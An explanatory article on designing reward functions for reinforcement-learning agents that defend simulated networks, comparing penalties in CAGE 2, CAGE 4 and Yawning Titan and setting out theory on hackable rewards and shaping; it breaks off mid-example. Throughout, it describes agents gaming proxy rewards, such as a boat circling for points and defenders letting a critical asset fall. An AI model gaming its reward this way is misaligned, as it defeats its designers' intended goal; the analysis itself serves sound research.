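# Reward functions for reinforcement learning agents that protect high-value assets

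## Reinforcement learning, rewards and the defence of a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. The designer supplies the reward function, the rule that produces this number. Some agents are trained to protect something, such as a factory's main server, a power line or a town in the path of a fire. The reward function then has to express that some losses matter far more than others, because the agent gets that information no other way. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in simulated computer networks, where a defending agent can lose the server thousands of times without causing real damage.

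### The learning problem

Learning proceeds in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment's state changes, and the agent receives a reward and an observation of the result. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end, which comes either after a fixed number of steps or at an event such as a win or a loss. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes.

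Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a set of guidelines that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, write the return from step *t* as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

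Here *r* is the reward at a given step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ at 0.99, a loss 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same loss now. With γ at 0.9, it counts for almost nothing, and a loss after the episode ends counts for nothing. This is a problem when defending against patient intruders, who, as Hicks and colleagues point out, may enter a network months or years before they attack. A designer who sets the discount factor and episode length has therefore decided much about which losses count before writing any penalties.

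In the textbook formulation, the Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent sees the full state. A network defender sees only alerts and logs and has to infer from them where the intruder is, which makes the problem partially observable. In a simulator, however, the designer can compute the reward from the true state, so the reward may penalise an agent for an intrusion it could not yet have located.

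### What the designer wants and what the agent maximises

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward function used in training is an imperfect proxy for this objective, and training only imperfectly produces the behaviour that the function rewards. When an agent gains proxy reward in a way that lowers its performance on the intended objective, researchers call this reward hacking.

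OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a faulty reward function, which comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race well enough, and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

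The circling boat scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, so more training would not have sent it to the finish line. DeepMind (2020) likewise noted that the points for targets had changed the optimal policy.

A boat may also circle because it has never come across the finish line, even though the game gives a large reward for crossing it. To a spectator, it looks the same as a boat that circles because the proxy reward favours circling. To tell them apart, the designer can take an example of the desired behaviour, such as a human's completed race, and compare its return with the agent's under the proxy reward. If the agent's return is higher, the reward is wrong, and a stronger learning algorithm will make matters worse. If the human's return is higher, the reward ranks at least these two behaviours correctly, and training has failed to find the better one. Longer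 training, more exploration or another algorithm may then help.

In practice, the two faults can hide each other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, note that agents commonly settle on policies that score poorly even on the proxy reward, and that better optimisation often changes behaviour suddenly. An agent may therefore behave acceptably under a bad reward because it has not yet found a way to exploit it.

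### The network-defence task

Hicks and colleagues describe the goal of network defence as minimising an adversary's disruption while keeping normal operations going for everyone else. Simulators model this as a game with colour-coded sides. The blue agent defends the network and is usually the only one that learns. The red agent attacks it, usually by following a fixed strategy. Some simulators also include green agents, which represent ordinary users. The blue agent's environment consists of the red and green agents as well as the machines. Mistakes made during training could disrupt a live network, so researchers have built many simulators. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) counted at least 32 in *Less is more?*.

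Blue's actions differ between simulators, but four are common. Blue can scan for signs of intrusion, remove the attacker from a machine, or restore a machine to a known good state, which interrupts whatever work the machine was doing. It can also place a decoy, a fake machine or service that delays the attacker or reveals its presence.

Yawning Titan, which the UK government developed, is about as abstract as such a simulator can be. In *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022) represent the network as a graph whose nodes are machines and whose edges are the connections along which an intruder can spread. They deliberately leave out operating systems, passwords and protocols. Each node has a vulnerability score and flags for whether blue has isolated it, whether red holds it, and whether blue knows that red holds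 it. If red has skill *s* and the node has vulnerability *v*, both at most 1, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability *s*²/(*s* + 1 − *v*). An attacker with skill 0.5 thus takes a node with vulnerability 0.5 one time in four, and an attacker with skill 1 always takes a node with vulnerability 1. Besides the four common actions, blue can reduce a node's vulnerability, isolate the node or reconnect it.

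Much of the evidence on rewards comes from one simple configuration of Yawning Titan, which Bates and colleagues used in 2025 and extended in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026). Its 2 to 50 nodes form a line with a single entry point. Red attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds. Blue can scan the network and restore a node, and in an extended version it can also place decoys. All nodes are worth the same, so the results are evidence of how well a reward trains an agent to keep a network clean, but only indirect evidence of how well it trains one to prioritise a particular asset.

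CAGE 2, the second in a series of public competitions, does have a critical asset. Its makers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, modelled a small factory network of 13 hosts in three subnets:

| Subnet | Hosts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| User | 5 user machines | Non-critical; red starts here |
| Enterprise | 3 servers and the defender's own machine | Supports the users |
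| Operational | 3 hosts and the operational server | The factory network depends on this server |

Red begins every episode with full control of one user machine, and blue can never evict it from that machine. To get further, red has to find the hosts on a subnet, find the services a host runs, exploit one of those services, and then escalate from ordinary access to full control. Once it controls the operational server, it can take the action Impact, which disrupts the server's work. Kiely and colleagues wrote three red agents. The first uses knowledge of the layout to take the shortest route to the server. The second works through each subnet host by host before moving on. The third does nothing, to test whether blue can recognise when there is no attack.

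Blue has 145 possible actions. Two of them, sleeping and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 come from eleven kinds of action (a close analysis of one host, Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy), each of which can be applied to any of the 13 hosts. Remove works only until red has escalated its access, so a defender that acts too slowly has to use Restore, which is more disruptive.

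The blue agent observes only 52 bits, four for each host. In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) model the attacker's progress as hidden from the defender, who observes only network activity that attackers and ordinary clients both generate. The green agent makes attacks harder to detect by producing false alarms (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). In 2024, TTCP, the allied defence-research programme that runs the competitions, released *CAGE Challenge 4*, a larger multi-agent version in which five blue agents share the defence and every host has a green user.

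### Why protection is hard to reward

A network defender cannot learn from wins as a chess program can because, as Bates and colleagues observe, it never reaches a state in which it has definitively won. Its best result is that nothing has happened so far. In CAGE 2 the highest possible return is zero, which blue earns if red gains no further ground and blue never uses Restore. A blue agent that does nothing throughout an episode against the idle attacker also earns zero, so the return alone cannot distinguish skill from a lack of attacks. Penalties also become rarer as the defence improves, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

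The most serious loss may be too rare for an agent to learn from. Bates and colleagues trained their CAGE 2 agents for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes of 100 steps. If some chain of events destroys the critical asset once in 100,000 episodes, there is a more than 75% chance that it never occurs in training. A huge penalty does not solve this problem. A penalty of 1,000 for an event that rare adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty per episode, the same as a penalty of 0.01 in every episode.

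A return measured against a scripted attacker applies only to that script, and real attackers look for whatever the defender has neglected. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained a defender and an attacker by reinforcement learning on a simulated network modelled on an emulated one. When alerts were noisy, their best trained defender kept costs below those of a hand-written rule. Against the trained attacker, the defenders' performance dropped significantly. A drop is what one would expect, but the experiment stayed inside the simulator and gives little indication of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

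Finally, defensive actions can themselves do damage. Disconnecting every machine is the surest way to keep an intruder from spreading, and Andrew and colleagues penalise blue's actions to rule out that kind of solution. If the penalty for restoring a host is too small, blue wipes machines so often that nobody can work, and if it is too large, blue leaves the intruder in place. Hammar and colleagues describe the defender as balancing two conflicting aims, maintaining service to clients and limiting the harm from attacks. If a simulator leaves out service to clients, blue has no reason to protect it. Hicks and colleagues warn that without realistic green agents, blue may learn to defend well while seriously disrupting normal traffic.

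### Dense and sparse rewards

Most designers have responded with dense reward functions, which reward or penalise the agent at most steps, for many different states and actions. In a typical example from Hicks and colleagues, the agent receives a penalty of 2 when the attacker compromises a host, a penalty of 1 for restoring a host, and a reward of 0.1 for doing nothing. The agent learns quickly because almost every action has an immediate consequence.

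The trouble is that every such list also sets how much unlike events count relative to each other. In this one, a fallen host counts as much as two restorations or twenty steps of inaction, and restoring a clerk's laptop carries the same penalty as restoring the operational server. The designer may have intended this, but more likely nobody thought about it. Bates and colleagues argue that these equivalences become impossible to manage properly as networks grow.

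A sparse reward is non-zero in only a few states. The simplest one for Yawning Titan gives one point only for each step that ends with the attacker controlling no nodes. It doesn't specify the value of nodes relative to actions, and it leaves the agent to work out how to keep the network clean. An agent that never reaches a rewarded state learns nothing, which is the usual objection to sparse rewards. Network defence largely avoids this problem because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent receives the reward early. Bates and colleagues caution that other safety-critical tasks may not share this advantage.

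Even in network defence, how often the reward arrives depends on details outside the reward function. If red moves last in each step and blue has no decoys, the network can be clean at the end of a step only when red does not attack, which happens one time in ten. The same one-point rule then produces a far sparser reward than its author may have intended.

Someone who trained a single agent on the 50-node version of Yawning Titan and got a bad run could easily blame the reward for a failure of training. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents on it with the one-point reward, with decoys available and with red and blue alternating who moved first. Across all 25, red held an average of about 27 nodes per step, more than half the network, but in the best run it held an average of 0.94 nodes. An agent that keeps the network that clean must collect the point far more often than one that has lost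 half of it. The reward therefore ranks the two policies correctly, but the learning algorithm mostly failed to find the better one.

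## Published reward functions and the priorities they encode

A published reward function is direct evidence of what its designers asked an agent to do. Dividing a larger penalty by a smaller one gives an exchange rate, which is the number of turns of the lesser loss an agent should accept to avoid one turn of the greater. The publications below give the penalties but not the exchange rates. Some of the rates look sensible, and others seem unlikely to be what anyone wanted.

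### CAGE 2

Kiely and colleagues, who organised the competition, give blue's reward for each turn as

$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - b - 10\,i$$

Here red fully controls *h* ordinary hosts and *s* servers. The term *b* is 1 if blue restores a machine on that turn, and *i* is 1 if red successfully uses Impact on the operational server. Subtracting 1 from *h* leaves out the user machine that red always holds.

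| What happens in a turn | Blue's reward |
|---|---|
| Red fully controls a user host or an operational host | −0.1 each, after the first |
| Red fully controls a server | −1 each |
| Red disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| Blue restores any machine | −1 |

Published accounts differ on what triggers the largest penalty. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to disruption of the operational server, whereas *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) attributes it to compromise of that server. The organisers' formula shows that disruption is the trigger. If red controls the operational server without using Impact, blue loses 1 point per turn, the same as for any other server.

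If red takes the operational server with 80 turns left and then does nothing more, blue loses 80 points under the formula but would lose 800 under King and colleagues' description. This difference rarely shows up in the competition, because its scripted attackers aim to use Impact. It would show up immediately with an intruder who wanted to copy the factory's files. King and colleagues trained their agents in the simulator itself, so the discrepancy probably did not affect their results.

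The penalty for one turn of disruption equals that for 100 turns of a captured user host, 10 turns of a captured server or 10 restorations. Red has to control the server to disrupt it, so the total penalty for such a turn is at least 11. Under these penalties, blue should restore a machine whenever doing so prevents, on average, more than about a tenth of a turn of disruption. The penalties give the factory's server the highest priority. Kiely and colleagues explain which events the penalties represent, but not why they chose these ratios.

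Adding everything into one number also hides which loss occurred. One of the best entries in the competition averaged between −11.8 and −11.0 over 100 turns against the attacker that takes the shortest route. An episode that scores −11 may contain one turn of disruption, eleven restorations and no disruption, or two user hosts controlled by red for 55 turns each, which most factory managers would not consider equally bad.

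The price of restoring a machine creates a less obvious priority. Restoring a user host costs 1 point at once and saves 0.1 on each turn that red would otherwise have held it. Leaving aside discounting and the chance that red spreads from that host, restoring it with *n* turns left pays only if

$$0.1\,n > 1, \quad \text{that is, } n > 10$$

When an intruder has captured a user host and fewer than ten turns remain, the blue agent scores higher by leaving the intruder there than by restoring the host. Restoring a captured server scores higher whenever more than one turn remains. Kiely and colleagues evaluated agents on episodes of 30, 50 and 100 turns, so the period in which a captured user host is not worth restoring takes up a third of the shortest episodes and a tenth of the longest.

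Discounting makes restoration even less attractive because it limits the total saving to 0.1/(1 − γ). At a γ of 0.99, the value that Bates and colleagues used, the limit is 10 points, and restoring a user host is still worthwhile with eleven turns left. At 0.9, the limit is exactly 1 point, so restoring a user host is never worthwhile, however long the episode.

Two things weaken this incentive in practice. The captured host may be red's route to the servers, and preventing one turn of disruption avoids a penalty as large as that for ten restorations. The standard 52-bit observation also contains no clock, so an agent that acts only on its current observation cannot tell the tenth turn from the ninetieth. An agent with a memory or a turn counter could learn to stop cleaning up near the end. On a real network, which has no final turn, the same habit would mean neglecting captured hosts.

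The formula gives no extra weight to the hosts on the route to the asset. Red can reach the operational server only through the operational hosts, as Foley and colleagues note, yet blue loses 0.1 for a captured operational host, the same as for any user's machine. Blue has to learn the importance of those hosts from the disruption that follows their loss. Red's ordinary access to a machine, before it escalates, carries no penalty.

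The reward function accounts for harm to users only through the penalty for Restore. King and colleagues list no penalty for Remove or any kind of decoy, so blue can use them without limit, even where they would get in users' way. Because Restore carries a penalty of 1 on any machine, blue loses only a tenth as much when it interrupts the operational server itself as when red does.

### Yawning Titan's default penalties

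Bates and colleagues reproduce the main terms of the reward in Yawning Titan's public code repository, leaving out some further conditions:

| Action or state | Blue's reward |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Scan the network, or reconnect a node | 0 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5, plus 4 times the reduction |
| Make a node safe | −0.5 |
| Restore a node | −1 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 |
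| Isolate a node | −10 |
| Red holds up to 30% of the nodes | 0 |
| Red holds more than 30% of the nodes | −1 for every node it holds |

On a network of 50 nodes, red can hold 15 before blue loses any reward. A blue agent that does nothing while red holds 15 nodes earns 0.5 per turn, or 50 points over 100 turns, the same as on a clean network. When red takes a sixteenth node, the reward for doing nothing drops from +0.5 to −15.5 per turn.

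Red usually keeps attacking. If it takes one node every turn, a defender that restores each node as it falls scores worse than one that does nothing for 15 turns and then restores one node per turn. Over those 15 turns, the first defender loses 15 points for restorations while the second gains 7.5 for doing nothing. After that, both lose points at the same rate, so the second finishes 22.5 points ahead, even though red holds 15 nodes for the rest of the episode. Because the rule counts all nodes equally, those 15 may include the one machine that the network exists to support.

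The rewards also discourage patching. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024), patching lowers a node's vulnerability by 0.2 by default. Blue receives a reward of 0.8 for the reduction and a penalty of 0.5 for the action. The net reward of 0.3 is less than the 0.5 for doing nothing, so patching is worthwhile only if it prevents enough losses later. While red stays under the 30% threshold, the lost nodes themselves carry no penalty, so patching can prevent little loss of reward.

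The penalty for isolating a node is ten times the penalty for restoring one, but in the terms that Bates and colleagues list, the blue agent incurs it only once, when it isolates the node. The penalty is therefore the same whether the agent reconnects the node on the next turn or leaves its users cut off for the rest of the episode.

Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and note that the repository doesn't clearly justify their sizes. A comparison between simulators supports this. In Yawning Titan, the penalty for a deceptive node is eight times the penalty for a restoration, while CAGE 2 has no penalty for a decoy. When Bates and colleagues wrote their own dense reward for Yawning Titan, they made the penalty for a decoy half that for a restoration, reasoning that wiping a machine disrupts more than briefly disturbing one of its services. A deceptive node is an entire fake machine,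 so some difference between the simulators is reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone would derive both penalties from the same view of deception's drawbacks.

Their version also subtracts 0.1 for doing nothing and 1 for every compromised node, starting with the first. They accurately describe it as a charitable simplification, since it removes both the reward for doing nothing and the 30% threshold. Results from training on it are therefore poor evidence of how agents behave under the original defaults.

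### A penalty for losing one particular node

None of those default terms refers to a specific node, but Yawning Titan lets a designer flag a node as high-value and end the episode when red takes it. Symes Thompson and colleagues describe a reward function that Collyer, Andrew and Hodges used in 2022. Each turn, blue receives a reward equal to the share of nodes that red does not hold, which is 1 when red holds none. Blue also receives −100 for losing the high-value node and +100 for reaching the last turn.

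The researchers chose both figures. *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*, a documentation page from Dstl, the British defence laboratory behind the simulator, gives a default reward of zero for losing and for reaching the last turn.

In an episode of 100 turns, these numbers give the high-value node more weight than everything else combined, a strong preference that a designer could defend. The per-turn shares add up to at most 100 points, whereas losing the node subtracts 100 points and forfeits a 100-point bonus. Each percentage point of risk to the node therefore lowers the expected reward by about 2 points, which is as much as the agent earns by keeping one of 50 ordinary nodes clean for the whole episode.

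It does not survive a longer episode. Suppose one defender keeps the whole network clean until the final turn of an episode of *T* turns and then loses the high-value node, for a return of about *T* − 101. Another protects that node throughout but keeps only a share *s* of the network, for a return of *sT* + 100. The defender that lost the critical asset scores higher when

$$T(1-s) > 201$$

This is impossible at 100 turns, but at 500 turns it happens whenever the second defender keeps less than about 60% of the network. Discounting also shrinks the survival bonus. With γ at 0.99, 100 points at the end of a 500-turn episode are worth about 0.7 points at the start. Lengthening the episode without adjusting the penalties therefore changes the priorities that the reward function encodes.

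Ending the episode on a loss also ends any penalties that are still accumulating. Under the default penalties above, a blue agent that had lost 20 of its 50 nodes to red, with no prospect of winning them back, would lose about 20 points every turn until the episode stopped. If losing a high-value node ended the episode and carried a reward of zero, the agent's best move would be to let that node fall. Even a penalty of 100 would be worth taking with more than five turns left. The reward that Collyer and colleagues used avoids this problem because its per-turn part never falls below zero.

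Dstl documents two further settings, both off by default. One multiplies the reward for surviving by the share of the network that blue still controls. The other shrinks the penalty for losing as blue gets closer to the last turn. The second may help an agent early in training by giving it credit for holding out longer, but it also penalizes losing the asset late less than losing it early, a preference the asset's owner is unlikely to share.

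King and colleagues used the same two numbers for a different purpose. In their version of Yawning Titan, blue earns 100 for reaching turn 500 with at least one host uncompromised and loses 100 if red compromises every host before then. They also describe the per-turn reward as the ratio of compromised to non-compromised hosts, which, read literally, would reward blue for losing machines. Their normalised scores show that they intended the opposite, since a score of 1.0 means that red compromised nothing.

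### Reachability of the critical server

A large penalty for losing a server does not require that anyone be able to use it. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, built usefulness into the reward. Their simulated network has 100 nodes and 172 links, and an attacker spreads along the links towards a critical server. Each turn the defender can isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, migrate the server to one of a few prepared locations, or do nothing. If the attacker takes the server, or the defender attempts an invalid action, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

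$$r_t = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{U_t}{N}\,\beta^t - C_t\,r_c\,\beta^t - m_t\,r_m$$

*U* is the number of nodes that cannot reach the server, *N* is the total number of nodes, and *C* is the number of nodes the attacker took that turn. The term *m* is 1 if the defender migrates the server. The penalties are *r*ₘ for migrating the server and *r*꜀ for each newly lost node. The constants α and β are at least 1.

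A defender gains little here by cutting the server off from everyone, because the second term grows with every node that loses contact. Han and colleagues trained several agents to find the best policy in two versions of the network. When the attacker could see about a third of the nodes, the best policy isolated four nodes and preserved 92 of the 100. When it could see about half, the best policy isolated five and preserved 82. With α and β at 1, and once the attacker has stopped gaining ground, 92 connected nodes give a reward of 0.92 per turn and 82 give 0.82. The reward therefore reflects the sacrifice of part of the network, which a reward based only on the server's safety would not.

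The penalty for losing the critical server is strangely small by comparison. It is −1 for that turn, the same as the penalty for an invalid action such as isolating a node the defender has already isolated.

The factor βᵗ, which Han and colleagues included to encourage agents to finish in as few steps as possible, makes this problem worse. If β is above 1, the penalties for unreachable and newly captured nodes grow every turn, while the penalty for losing the server stays at −1. With α at 1 and β at 1.05, βᵗ reaches 4.3 by turn 30, and a safe server that half the network cannot reach scores about −1.16, lower than a lost one. The paper gives no values for α, β or the two node penalties, so this example shows what the formula permits and may not describe the agents that Han and colleagues trained. With α and β both at 1, the reachability term alone cannot bring the reward below zero.

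The formula also does not account for how long the attacker holds a node. The defender receives the penalty *r*꜀ only on the turn of capture, so a node held for fifty turns adds no more penalty than one the defender isolates and patches immediately, as long as both nodes can still reach the server. CAGE 2 is better in this respect because it applies a penalty on every turn of control. Neither reward function increases the penalty for a node next to the critical server.

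### Weights that follow the mission

CAGE 4 takes a third approach and bases penalties mainly on what happens to users. The setting is a military base with two deployed networks, A and B, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. An episode has a preparatory phase, then a mission phase in network A, then a mission phase in network B. TTCP lists three penalties for each zone and phase. In the table below, the first number is the penalty when a user's local work fails, the second when a user cannot reach a service, and the third when red uses Impact or a user connects to a compromised service.

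| Zone | Preparation | Mission A active | Mission B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

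When a mission begins, the penalties for failed local work and for red's interference in the mission's operational zone rise from 1 to 10. The same machine is therefore critical in one phase and ordinary in the next, which a fixed list such as CAGE 2's cannot represent.

The penalty for failed access to services instead falls from 1 to 0. This is mostly because TTCP's communication policy disconnects the active operational zone from every other zone, so its users are no longer supposed to reach services elsewhere. But they can still use services inside their own zone, and blue loses nothing when those fail.

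The penalties are tied to users' work, so the penalty for a defensive action depends on whose work it interrupts. Restoring a host takes five turns, during which its user cannot work. If the user tries to work on every turn, blue can lose up to 50 points in an active operational zone, but at most 5 in the preparatory phase. TTCP's tables list no separate penalty for Restore, whereas CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for restoring any machine at any time.

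Under these tables, blue loses points when red uses Impact, when a user connects to a compromised service or when a user's work fails, but not when red merely controls a machine, so a quiet intruder incurs no penalty. This is a serious omission for a base whose secrets matter as much as its uptime.

Some entries are also hard to explain. Restricted zone B carries penalties of 1, 1 and 1 during mission A. Restricted zone A carries 1, 3 and 3 during mission B, although the two networks have the same structure and TTCP describes every zone outside the active mission as having the same low priority. The contractor network, from which the drones are controlled, carries penalties of 5 before the missions and none during them. It has no blue agent, and red always keeps a foothold there.

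The weights rise only when the mission starts, but an intruder can prepare well in advance. During the preparatory phase, a host in operational zone B counts for no more than a host in zone A, even though it will later count for ten times as much. An agent can in principle learn to protect the zone B host early, because the return includes the later penalties, but discounting weakens this incentive. At a γ of 0.99, a penalty of 10 that is 230 turns ahead counts for slightly less than a penalty of 1 now, and TTCP evaluates agents on episodes of 500 turns.

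## What theory says about optimising a proxy reward

All the reward functions above differ in some way from what a network's owner would want. Some differences are harmless, but others lead a defender to give up the asset it was meant to protect. Since the late 1990s, researchers have proved several results about which differences cause harm. The results are exact, but most describe the worst case, and those about reinforcement learning assume the agent sees the full state, which a network defender does not.

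### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It rests on a simple property of returns. For a policy π, let *F*^π(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The visit counts depend only on the policy and the reward function only supplies prices, so the return is linear in the visit counts.

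Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. An unhackable pair of rewards is uninteresting if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically.

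Take a network of nine ordinary machines and one critical server. The proxy gives one point per turn for each clean machine, including the server. The owner values the server at 10 and each other machine at 1. Three policies give these averages per turn:

| Policy | Server | Other machines clean | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the server | Clean | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Guard the rest | Lost | 9 | 9 | 9 |
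| Do little | Lost | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The proxy and the true objective are hackable here, because an agent that switches from guarding the server to guarding the rest gains 2 points of proxy reward but loses 7 points of true value.

Giving the server a larger weight in the proxy can put the three policies in the right order but still misrank mixtures of them. With weight *w*, guarding the server scores *w* + 6, so any weight above 3 is enough to order the three policies correctly. But suppose the weight is 4 and a trained agent randomises, guarding the server in 75% of episodes and doing little in the other 25%. This mixture has a proxy reward of 8 and a true value of 12.5. Guarding the rest scores 9 on both, so the proxy wrongly ranks it above the mixture. Only a weight of exactly 10 removes every such reversal.

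Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general situation. If a set of stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state) contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it must be equivalent on it. Containing an open set means that at some policy in the set, the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The theorem assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. It makes no other assumption about how the environment responds to actions.

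The set of all stochastic policies satisfies the condition. So do the set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small, and the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. The theorem therefore still applies if a designer assumes that training will eliminate the bad policies.

The proof is geometric. An open set of policies corresponds to an open region in the space of visit counts. Returns are linear in visit counts, so the points with equal return under a given reward form a flat surface through that region. If the surfaces for two rewards cross, the wedge between them contains points where one return is higher than at the crossing and the other is lower. Because the region is open, some policy lies in that wedge, and the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same surfaces. By linearity, any two policies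 that tie under one reward also tie under the other, even outside the region. Since no pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders either, the two rewards give the same ranking.

When the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, such as the deterministic ones, a proxy can differ from the true objective without ever reversing its ranking. In the example, a weight of 3 does this for the three original policies by making guarding the server and guarding the rest tie at 9 points. Skalse and colleagues stated that such a proxy exists for any finite set of policies with at least two different lists of visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and a reward can only rank the two correctly, reverse them or tie them, so it cannot tie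 some policies while ranking others correctly.

An unhackable proxy doesn't guarantee that the agent will protect the server. With a weight of 3, two policies tie for the highest proxy reward, and an agent that maximises the proxy may settle on the one that loses the server.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a room-cleaning robot to offer a rule of thumb for additive rewards. A designer can safely leave details out of the reward if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in. A reward that covers only the critical server meets this test if the server is worth more than all the other machines combined. In an organisation with thousands of laptops, the laptops together may be worth more than the server, even though no single laptop matters much.

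### How much a reversal costs

The definition is very strict because it counts every reversal, however small. With a server weight of 4, the worst reversal among mixtures of the three policies lowers true value by 5.25 points per turn. With a weight of 9.9, it lowers true value by about 0.05, which no owner would notice, yet both proxies count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals above some size. They also point out that their definition includes excellent policies with a low proxy return, which an agent maximising the proxy is unlikely to find.

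A hackable reward does not always lead to a bad policy. With a weight of 4, guarding the server still earns the highest proxy return, so an agent that optimises perfectly does the right thing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a designer who knows two rewards are hackable still cannot tell whether the resulting policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward. Under that definition, hacking occurs only if the proxy's best policy does worse than a reference policy.

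A wrong simulator can cause the same trouble as a wrong reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on any policy set containing an open set, some policy has a higher return than another in the simulator but a lower one in the real environment, unless both give the same ranking of policies or all policies have the same return in one of them. The proof compares the directions in which a small change of policy raises each return fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some change raises one return and lowers the other. This argument also applies to rewards, so it gives a second proof of the theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

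The paper also limits how large these reversals can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per turn, let *H* = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what follows an action. Rearranging the paper's bound, the simulator and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions, where

$$\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{1/\delta + H - 1}$$

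With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, ε is about 0.8, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ at 0.99, it is about 50 out of a maximum of 100, so a 1% error in the simulator can lead to an error of about half the maximum return. The bound is tight, though a typical simulator error will do less damage than the worst possible one. The designer of a network defender therefore faces a trade-off, because a short horizon makes the simulator more trustworthy but also makes the agent ignore a patient intruder.

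### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often add rewards for progress, known as shaping, because the event they care about is too rare to learn from. An early attempt at shaping is still the standard warning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned reward while riding towards the goal on each lap and lost none while riding away.

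Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, and adds to each step's reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the state before the step and *s*′ the state after it. Over *T* steps the discounted additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

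because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot change its starting state, and with discounting the final term fades to nothing as *T* grows. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to know something about the environment that rules this out.

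A bonus for evicting an attacker shows what can go wrong. Say that a defender loses 1 point for every turn on which red controls the critical server, and the designer adds 5 points each time blue removes red from it. Removal is free. Red returns on the turn after each removal unless blue closes the route it uses, which is also free. Over 100 turns, ignoring discounting, three defenders score as follows:

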